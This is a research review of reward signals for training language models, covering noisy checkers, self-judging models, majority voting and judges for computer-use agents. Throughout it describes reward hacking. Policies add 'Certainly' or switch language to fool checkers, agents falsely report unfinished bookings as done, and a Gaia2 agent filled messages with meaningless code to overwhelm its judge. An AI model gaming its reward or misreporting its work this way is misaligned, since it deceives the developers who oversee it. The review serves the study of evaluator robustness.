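*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of different kinds of error. Its policies learned to add and subtract long decimals, and a program checked their results against the right answers. With a correct checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. The team then added errors to the checker.

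Random errors shrink the learning signal without changing its direction. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.6 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 under a perfect checker, so the policy still learns to be right, but more slowly. In the experiment, random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Earlier studies disagree about how much noise is tolerable. Egashira and colleagues report that one found little loss with 40% of rewards flipped, while another found a stronger effect that a change to the algorithm could correct.

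A checker that consistently rejected some right answers also only delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo3-7B filled its answers with repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. However, a policy can't avoid rejection if the checker rejects every answer to a class of questions.

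Consistently accepting some wrong answers was much worse. One checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly". A policy that gets 20% of its answers right can raise its average reward from 0.2 to 1 by learning to add that word, which is far easier than learning arithmetic. Once every attempt contains it, all the scores are equal and learning stops. Training levelled off below the level reached with a correct checker.

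When the rewarded word was "python", performance fell almost to zero. The policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, instead of simply adding the word to its usual reasoning, and so it unlearned how to do the calculation.

To explain the difference, the team averaged the true advantages of all the outputs that contain a given pattern. Suppose one of four attempts is right, which gives it a true advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the pattern appears in the right attempt and one wrong one, its average is +0.58. If it appears only in a wrong attempt, its average is −0.58. Common patterns led to a plateau if their average was positive and to collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Similarly, in the Tsinghua-led experiment with planted biases, self-praise took hold late because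 it first appeared mostly in bad answers.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but it led to worse results because it pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

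With the correct checker used once every ten steps, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Fitting the results together

These experiments suggest that random error mostly slows learning, while training amplifies a consistent error in favour of an output the policy can produce. Each update makes the favoured output more common, so the judge makes the same error more often. An error in favour of an output the policy never produces has no effect.

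This can explain why some cheap judges worked well for Plesner and colleagues. Not all of these judges were inaccurate. In the initial screening, Gemma 4 31B agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 90% of criteria and cost less than a dollar per thousand answers, while the more expensive Grok 4.20 agreed on 79%. Many of the remaining errors may have been random or affected all attempts in a group equally. In the Scale AI study, by contrast, the policy increasingly exploited its weak judge's errors.

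The team didn't test this explanation on the twelve judges, sort the judges' errors into random and consistent ones, or look specifically for reward hacking. Under every judge, answers to the PRBench questions grew to about 4,900 tokens, close to the limit of 5,000, which is a warning sign of reward hacking. The longer answers may have been more complete, or the policies may have exploited a bias towards long answers in the judges. If the reference judges share that bias, the exploitation would not show up in the final scores.

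The evidence that random error is fairly harmless is also limited. Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in arithmetic, where a right answer is easy to recognise. When the task was to explain access decisions, noise of 15% or more left the policy worse than before training, at least in the original experiment. With less cautious optimiser update settings, the run with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083, and one run with the exact reward fell to about 0.40.

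A developer can still check for consistent errors before training, without knowing the true reward for every possible output. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a scorer's selection error on examples of known quality. For an ordinary judge, these could be good answers and deliberately damaged copies, with a fact missing, an irrelevant paragraph added or a date changed. The check covers only the kinds of damage the developer thinks to include. In the four-explanation example, the sufficiency scorer's measured selection error would fall from 0.25 to zero if the developer left out the explanation that cites everything.

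## Kimi K2 and RLLM: judges trained on checkable tasks and used on others

Many tasks in mathematics and programming have known answers, so a developer can measure a judge's errors on them and train the judge by rewarding correct verdicts. Few tasks in essay writing, advice or conversation have known answers. If skill at judging carried over from checkable tasks to these, training a judge on mathematics could improve the rewards for them too. Kimi K2 and RLLM both rely on this transfer to some extent.

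### Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes two kinds of reward. Programs and answer keys score most of the mathematics and code, while K2 scores its own output on work such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The company's announcement on the Kimi website also lists research reports as work that K2 scores itself.

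K2 writes several answers to a prompt. The same model, now acting as the critic, compares them in pairs and ranks them, guided by three sets of rubrics:

- Three core rubrics ask for a clear and relevant answer, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question.
- Two prescriptive rubrics are bans. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer or how it fulfilled the request.
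- Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but the critic may weigh any other rubric against its own preferences. What counts as a good response therefore depends partly on what K2 learned earlier, including from the human preference data Moonshot used to prepare it as a judge.

The bans are meant to prevent reward hacking. The second covers both the self-praise that the Tsinghua-led team inserted in its experiments and the Meta and Yale policies' endorsements of their own answers. Moonshot added two more defences elsewhere in training. One is a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The other sets a length budget for each type of task and penalises answers that exceed it, which limits what the policy can gain from a judge's preference for long answers.

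Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. According to its list of limitations, the prescriptive rules also forbid disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", although the published wording of the two bans doesn't mention either. A rule meant to stop the model from saying "this answer is thorough" can easily also stop it from saying "this answer may be wrong", because both are remarks about the answer's quality. The core rubrics also call for a single, definite answer when the user wants a choice made. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty.

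During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with K2's latest attempts at checkable tasks. This should help the critic stay accurate as K2's outputs change, at least on those tasks. Moonshot also expects the objective results to improve the critic's more subjective judgments. That is plausible for some skills, such as noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. But the critic can't learn from mathematics problems whether a joke is funny, and training on them doesn't directly correct it if it scores overconfident advice too highly.

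In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes by human readers. The self-critique reward was only one of many things that shaped the finished model, so the ranking doesn't show how much the critic contributed or whether its training on checkable tasks helped.

### RLLM: training the judge first

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tested judge training more directly in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their method, RLLM, uses a language model as the reward model. They first train a judge with verifiable rewards, then use that judge to train a policy.

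The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each mathematics or science problem, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer correct or incorrect. This produced 18,774 training examples, balanced between right and wrong answers. The judge reasoned about each answer, gave a verdict, and earned a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label. This recipe is called J1, and *OpenReward* (2025) describes it as one of several attempts to train judges with verifiable rewards.

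The team then trained the policy on 3,000 "hard-to-verify" mathematics problems, whose answers a rule-based program can't reliably check. For example, a matrix or a piecewise function can be written correctly in several ways. The team tested the policy on five mathematics contests with easily checked answers and on a set of physics problems that o3 graded. In the table, an "untrained" judge is one that had no special training in judging.

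| Reward during training | Reference answer | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Best of three conventional reward models | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | No | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
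| Qwen3-32B, untrained | Yes | 41.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

The trained judge gave the best results, but an untrained judge produced most of the improvement too. Without reference answers, using the untrained Qwen3-32B as the judge raised the mathematics average by 6.7 points, and the trained version raised it by 8.2. Nearly all of the 1.5-point difference comes from one contest, HMMT 2024. On the other four, the trained judge's lead averages 0.3 points.

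Giving the trained judge reference answers raised its accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 92%, but the policy did no better in mathematics. The phrase "without reference answers" applies only to the second stage, since the judge had already learned from GPT-OSS-120B's labels.

Even the small policy improved when it judged itself, from 35.2 to 38.8. Plesner and colleagues, by contrast, saw a collapse when Qwen3 8B judged a policy built from the same model. But training the small judge on its own answers barely changed its accuracy, and the resulting policy scored 37.8. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the policy.

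### How far the judging skill carried

The team also used the judge, which had been trained on hard-to-verify problems, on 3,000 easy-to-verify ones. The policy reached 41.2 without reference answers and 40.9 with them, compared with 39.6 for the rule-based checker and 37.3 for a conventional reward model. The judge therefore worked on a new type of answer within mathematics. The comparison didn't include an untrained Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't show how much the judge's training mattered.

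The physics result is evidence of a different kind of transfer, that of the policy's learning rather than the judge's. The policy trained only on mathematics and improved somewhat in physics, but the judge never scored physics answers during that training.

For conversation, the team used 1,000 prompts from real chats and had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge compare answers in pairs, scoring each from 0 to 10. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% when trained with the better of two conventional reward models. On Arena-Hard, its score rose from 6.4 to 8.5 on hard prompts and from 6.9 to 14.7 on creative writing. Training with one of the conventional reward models gave a slightly higher creative writing score, 15.8, but both lowered the score on hard prompts.

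These results show that a judge can provide a useful reward for conversation, at least when GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 evaluate the answers. The experiments don't test whether learning to judge mathematics makes a model better at judging conversation. Aggarwal and colleagues call RLLM a single recipe for all three kinds of task, but they leave training the judge for conversation to future work.

Comparing answers mattered more on the hard prompts than on creative writing. When the judge scored each answer alone, the policy fell to 5.3 on hard prompts, below its starting point. Comparing all pairs gave 8.5, and comparing three answers at a time gave 10.1. On creative writing, scoring each answer alone already gave 12.4, and groups of three did slightly worse than pairs.

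Another experiment by the team suggests that judging skill can be narrow. They trained two more copies of Qwen3-32B with the same recipe, but on answers from other models, one weaker and one stronger than the policy. Both judges became more accurate on answers like those they had trained on. When used as rewards for Qwen3-1.7B, however, they produced policies that scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 from the untrained judge. The subject was still mathematics, and only the source of the answers had changed. The gaps are small, but if judging skill doesn't reliably carry over between answers from different models, it may not carry over from mathematics to essays.

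Specialised training can also leave a judge worse than a general-purpose model. The same paper tested general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether two final answers are equivalent. When the training problems mostly had short numerical answers, it worked about as well as a rule-based checker or GPT-OSS-120B. With equations, matrices and similar objects as answers, the results diverged:

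| Checker during training | Average score, simple answers | Average score, complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The untrained policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 13.3, so training with general-verifier on complex answers made it worse. On 168 difficult human-labelled cases, general-verifier was right 83% of the time, but 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the earlier finding that wrongly accepting answers is especially harmful. The small verifier may have lacked the ability to compare complex answers, so its narrow training may not be the only cause.

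### Endogenous reward: reading a reward from probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues at Nanjing University argue in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) that every language model already contains a general reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer's tokens, without asking the model to judge the answer.

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and infers what reward the expert was pursuing. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used it to fine-tune language models at Google DeepMind. Li and colleagues add that ordinary training has done the work in advance:

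1. Treat the people who wrote the training text as the expert, and each token as an action.
2. Many rewards could explain the same text. To choose among them, assume that the expert picks a token a in context s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Q is the token's long-term value, and α sets how random the choice is.
3. Look for the Q that makes the training text most probable. Next-token prediction pursues the same objective, because a language model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the same formula. The logits are therefore a solution for Q.
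4. Subtract the value of the context that follows each token. What remains is the reward for that token.

When the token rewards are added up over a whole answer y to a prompt x, the values in between cancel:

r(y) = α log p(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every attempt in a GRPO group and cancels too. The reward then ranks answers by their probability under the original model. If one answer is a hundred times as probable as another, its reward is higher by 4.6α.

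The main weakness is that a widespread misconception can be more probable than an unusual but correct statement. The formula also favours short answers, because extra tokens can only lower the total. With α = 1 and a probability of 0.8 for each token, 100 tokens give a log-probability of −22 and 200 tokens give −45.

The proofs assume that the expert behaves as step 2 describes with respect to the true reward, which would make better text more common. This is a strong assumption about internet text. *LC-ERD* (2026) proves that the recovered reward is unique in a certain sense, but it relies on a similar assumption.

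The model must also be close to the expert. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context, and H the length of the answer. Li and colleagues prove that the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. With α = 1 and a 500-token answer, this bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.004, so the model would have to match the expert's probability for every token to within about 0.4%, even in very rare contexts.

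A second theorem compares the original model with one trained on its endogenous reward. The upper bound on loss grows with H²ε for the original model and with Hε for the trained one. Because these are only upper bounds, the trained model isn't guaranteed to be better in any particular case. The theorem also doesn't account for errors in the training itself. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the trained model is already optimal for its own reward.

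The first results are mixed. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2% with the endogenous reward. The best conventional reward model in the comparison averaged 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model to judge the answers averaged 64.6%. The endogenous reward was 85% accurate on chat and 91% on safety, but only 57% on mathematics and 53% on code, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

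As with RULER, the prompt is part of the reward's specification, because instructions can change the probabilities that determine the reward. With a system prompt describing academic preferences, the method picked the preferred answer in 77% of academic cases and 53% of entertainment cases. With an entertainment prompt, it did so in 30% of academic cases and 72% of entertainment cases.

In the only reinforcement learning test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The test used only this reward and this model. In the team's example, the trained model gave a short, clear solution, while the original drifted into nonsense. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to stop before this happens, which a reward that favours short, probable text would encourage. Li and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce a model's existing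 biases and false beliefs, and suggest occasional corrections from people or rules.

### RLAR: a different reward for each query

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to choose a reward function for each query, rather than relying on one judge for everything. The agent runs on GPT-5 and receives the query, the policy's answer and a reference answer. If its library contains a suitable scoring tool, it uses that. Otherwise it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model or writes a checking program in Python. New tools must pass a check before they join the library.

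Feng and colleagues trained two policies on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The table shows the average over all their tests.

| Reward during training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Rewards that people chose for each type of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

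RLAR beat the plain GPT-5 judge by less than two points on each policy, but had a clearer advantage in efficiency. An 80-step run used about 24 million GPT-5 tokens and 72 hours of GPU time, compared with 120 million tokens and 288 hours for the judge.

GPT-5 also evaluated chat and provided half of each translation score, which probably favours the policy trained with GPT-5 as its judge. That policy scored higher than RLAR's in chat, at 78.3 to 74.8 with Qwen3-8B, but RLAR's did better on most of the tests that a program scored.

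The averages partly measure formatting, because the two main mathematics datasets required different ways of marking the final answer. When trained with three of the reward models, Qwen3-8B used one format for both datasets and scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school problems. With one of these reward models, its score on the other, harder dataset rose from 19.8 to 72.6, well above RLAR's 59.8. This policy did the mathematics well, but its average was low because it did not follow the format instructions.

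A separate test supports choosing among specialists. On 400 questions from RewardBench 2, an agent based on GPT-5.1 chose a reward model for each question from the 50 best on the leaderboard. The models it chose identified the better answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for models chosen at random. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.5%.

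RLAR still needs reference answers. Where the datasets had no human answers, the team used GPT-5's. The agent also learns about a reward model largely from its developer's published description, and the check on a new model only compares RLAR's summary with that description. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated or dishonest description could mislead the system.

### Majority voting: a reward without a judge

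When answers are short enough to match exactly, a policy's own attempts can supply a label. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Attempts that agreed with it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. This requires only questions and a program that extracts the final answers, without a judge, reference answer or rubric.

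The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the benchmark MATH-500. Training on the true answers gave only slightly better results on MATH-500. Results varied by model and subject. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA.

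Zuo and colleagues were surprised that voting helped on AIME, where the majority was right on only 37% of questions at first. They point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and rightly earned zero.

This explanation is incomplete, because the few wrong rewards can matter most. Suppose 11 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 3 are right and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. Those 50 get the correct reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But under GRPO, the 11 attempts that agree have an advantage of +2.20, while the rest, including the 3 right ones, have −0.46. Training on this question therefore pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. The overall gain must come from questions where the most common answer is right, or from habits learned there that help elsewhere.

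*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this error can grow when training rewards the popular wrong answer, which then gets a larger share of the votes in the next round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards all information about the other answers, one of which may be right. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only when agreement is strong. This protects against weak majorities but not against mistakes the model makes confidently.

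More votes don't solve this either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error caused by too few votes from the error that would remain with unlimited votes. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and scattered answers otherwise. With 64 votes, the wrong answer wins about four times in five, and with 1,000 it wins almost every time. Their method reduces the harm from having too few votes, but they note that the remaining error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

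Voting doesn't work for essays or travel plans, because no two attempts match exactly. For mathematics, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check the attempts, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

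## Gaia2, Corecraft and computer-use agents: judging what an agent did in software

A judge that scores an essay or a mathematical answer can see the finished work. OpenPipe's email agent, ART·E, also only had to return an answer, which the judge could compare with a known one. But many agents have to change something, for example by issuing a refund or making a booking. The result is then in a database or on someone else's website, and the judge has to work out from a recording of the attempt whether the change was made.

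### A booking that never happened

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at 7 p.m. on Friday. The agent finds the restaurant, picks the time, enters the user's name and presses the button. The site then asks for a code it has just sent to the user's phone. The agent mistakes this page for a confirmation and reports, "I've booked your table," although the restaurant has no booking.

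The only evidence against this report may be one line of text on one of several dozen screenshots, and sometimes the recording doesn't contain the evidence at all. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hidden state of the software, such as its files and databases, from what the agent can observe, such as a screenshot. Whether the table is booked depends on the hidden state, but a judge with only the recording has to infer this from what the agent observed. The agent may also have done something the user didn't ask for, such as booking a second table at another restaurant.

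Suppose the agent attempts this task eight times. One attempt books the table, three stop at the code and report success, and four stop there and report failure. A judge that accepts the reports as true gives a reward of 1 to the real booking and the three false reports, and 0 to the rest. Under GRPO, the four rewarded attempts have an advantage of +1 and the four honest failures have −1. The update encourages the three false reports along with the booking, and discourages admitting failure. With a correct judge, only the booking would have a positive advantage.

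Wrongly rejecting a success usually does less harm than accepting a failure, as Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic. If the judge overlooks the real booking and rejects all eight attempts, the policy learns nothing from them. False reports of a booking are also easier to learn than real bookings, because the policy can produce them whatever the website does.

### How often judges accept a failed attempt

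*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,302 recorded attempts by four language models at web tasks, from online shopping to updating records in business software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and labelled each attempt for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

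The table compares some of the twelve judges with the scripted checks that came with the tasks. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that were accepted.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as structured text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
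| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as structured text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge based on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Scripted checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The scripted checks were more precise but rejected 44% of the successful attempts. One script rejected a sentence naming the right national park because it accepted only the name on its own. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar weakness in the scripts for OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Every attempt the scripts accepted was a real success, but two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly rejected 34 others. In one, the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

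The judges often made mistakes by accepting the agent's claims. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success.

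A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every success rate, because the error differs between agents. On the WebArena tasks, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses their order. A judge that is more lenient towards some agents than others can also become more lenient as a policy changes during training, and the rising score would look like progress.

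Newer judges wrongly accept fewer failed attempts but wrongly reject more successful ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same recordings. The language models that wrote out their judgments had 77% to 89% precision but accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful attempts. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions, accepted 88% of the successful attempts with 65% precision.

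Side effects remain much harder to detect. When Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, more than nine in ten side-effect warnings were false alarms. The newer language models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* reached an F1 of only 27% to 34% on side effects, compared with 84% or more on repetition. Benchmarks also score side effects differently. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which has 272 recordings of computer use, counts an attempt as a failure if it leaves an unrequested change that someone would have to undo. *AgentRewardBench* labels success and side effects separately, so an agent that booked the right table and also an unwanted one could pass there and fail in *CUARewardBench*.

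### False successes on computers and phones

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test from websites to whole computers and phones. They recorded agents attempting tasks of up to 100 steps on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 recordings, 43% of them successes.

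The team tested 27 judges, which normally saw the last five screenshots and the text of every step. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 especially hard recordings, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. Since 70% of the hard recordings are failures, a judge that rejected every recording would have done as well. The average judge scored 52%.

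Across all judges, wrongly accepting a failure was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a success. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. An experiment with the inputs suggests that the judges relied mostly on the agent's own account, so they could easily accept a failed attempt that ended with a confident claim. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved its accuracy by less than half a point on average, while removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points.

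The value of a judge that is about 90% accurate depends on how often the agent succeeds. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successes and 11.1% of the failures. On the benchmark's mixture, this gives a precision of about 86%, meaning that about 86% of the attempts it accepted were successes. If an agent succeeded in only one attempt in ten, the same rates would give a precision of 48%. A policy that is just starting to learn a difficult task also succeeds rarely, so the judge's acceptances are least reliable early in training, when the policy most needs guidance.

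A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because those three made mistakes on the same recordings. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool was right, but the vote didn't reveal which one. Individual verdicts were also unstable. When a judge read the same recordings again with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed.

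### Checking claims against the screenshots

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, designed a judge that relies less on the agent's account. Most of the team works at Microsoft, and the judge is called the Universal Verifier. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the attempt, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them.
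2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones for every criterion.
3. It scores the criteria using these screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claims.
4. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects.
5. The judge returns a process score for how well the agent worked and a verdict on whether the user got the result.

In the restaurant example, one criterion might be that the site confirmed the booking. The page asking for a code would be highly relevant to that criterion, so the judge would examine it even if the agent took many more steps afterwards. An agent that does everything right but runs into a login page can get full credit for process and still fail on the outcome. A developer could therefore reward careful work without counting it as a completed booking.

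The team compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges on 140 recordings labelled by the team's own annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators. Each cell in the table gives the figures for these two sets in that order.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
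| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the judge's design, not to the stronger language model. The second set supports this, because with the same model the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failures and the older designs accepted 26% and 28%. On the first set, however, much of the improvement came from the stronger model, which cut the share of failures WebVoyager accepted from 45% to 10%. The team also tested versions of its judge on the first set while developing it, so the 8% is a better estimate than the 1% of how often it will accept failures on new tasks. The judge still rejects nearly a third of real successes, but for training this is probably a good trade-off for accepting fewer failures.

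Human labels are uncertain too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their initial verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had missed, or they may have deferred to a detailed explanation. The team also rechecked 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had labelled successful, and disputed eight of them. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. But if the experts were too generous, the precision of the judges in that benchmark is even lower than it appears.

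### The Gaia2 incident

A developer who controls the software can avoid much of this guesswork by logging everything the agent does. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 tasks that a team at Meta built in a simulated phone with 12 apps. For each task, people specified the smallest set of changes that solves it. The agent can look up information freely, and the checker examines only the actions that change something, including messages to the user.

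The checker tries to match each required change with something the agent did. Ordinary code compares the parts that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to, and checks the order and timing of the actions. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message. For a booking, the code would look for the booking action, so the agent could not pass by falsely reporting that it had made the booking.

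On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the checker had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. When the same language model received all the actions and criteria and judged the attempts alone, its precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures. The combined checker needs far more human work, because someone has to write the correct actions for every task. It can also be too strict, rejecting an agent that sends the right message through the wrong one of two messaging apps.

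The checker was weakest where it still depended on the language model. Some Gaia2 tasks are only requests for information, so the final message is the only action to check. When the team trained an agent with an early version of the checker as its reward, the agent learned to fill these messages with increasingly complex, meaningless code that overwhelmed the language model into accepting them. The team then added another language-model check, the same for every task, to assess the style of a message. They report that in later experiments this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

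The Meta and Yale researchers had less success when they changed their judge's instructions to describe a particular deception. The difference may be that the Gaia2 messages were gibberish, which a style check can detect without the right answer. A fluent message with a false answer would pass that check, and the original comparison with the correct answer would still have to catch it. Froger and colleagues give no figures for how common the exploit was or how long they trained after the repair, so it is hard to tell how robust the repair is.

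The team also describes a way to test the checker before using it. They take the correct actions for a task and make changes that they know should either keep the solution valid or make it invalid. For a booking task, a developer might reword the message to the user in one copy and move the booking to Saturday in another. The checker should accept the first and reject the second. Nobody has to label new attempts, so the team can repeat the test quickly after each change to the checker.

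Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only behaviour someone anticipated, and that altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. For example, a test that moved dates and reworded messages would not have included pages of meaningless code. The 450 labelled attempts are more realistic because they come from agents running on various models. But those agents had probably not trained against the checker, so the precision of 0.99 may not hold for an agent that has.

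### Looking beyond the recording

In most software, nobody has written down the correct actions in advance. A judge can still check the result if it has access to the software after the attempt. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to take two photos with a phone. The screenshots may not show whether the camera saved anything. A language model therefore turns the goal into a question about the phone's state, such as which photos are new, and a second agent opens the gallery to find the answer. The language model then compares what the second agent found with what the recording of the attempt suggests, and decides on the reward. In the restaurant example, the second agent would open the user's list of bookings.

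Looking up whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On three sets of phone tasks, ProRe's checking agent completed 64% to 67% of the lookups but only 28% to 54% of the original tasks, and the lookups took about half as many steps. ProRe judged more than 3,000 attempts with an average accuracy of 93.7%, up to 5.3% better than judges that only read the recording. But about a third of the lookups failed, and a checking agent that can't find the list of bookings may conclude that there is no booking. A lookup that checks only the goal can also miss an unwanted second booking.

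Dai and colleagues used these rewards to decide when an agent should try again, which raised its success rate by up to 22.4%. Their analysis shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the judge is right with probability c, then with unlimited retries the share of tasks that end in a real success approaches

p c / (p c + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, retrying can raise its success rate to at most 71% with a judge that is 85% accurate, and to at most 86% with one that is 93.7% accurate. The limit exists because the agent stops at the first attempt the judge accepts, even if that attempt failed. The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on successes and failures. Retrying doesn't change the agent, so this result is not evidence about training with ProRe's rewards.

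*SmartSnap* (2025) instead requires the agent to collect a small set of evidence, while it works, that the task is complete. The judge then examines that set. For example, after submitting a booking, an agent would open the list of bookings and save a screenshot of it. This reduced the computation needed for judging and raised the success rate on AndroidLab, a set of phone tasks. The agent also learns to check its own work, which could prevent some honest mistakes. But because the agent chooses what the judge sees, it may learn to leave out a screenshot that shows an unwanted side effect.

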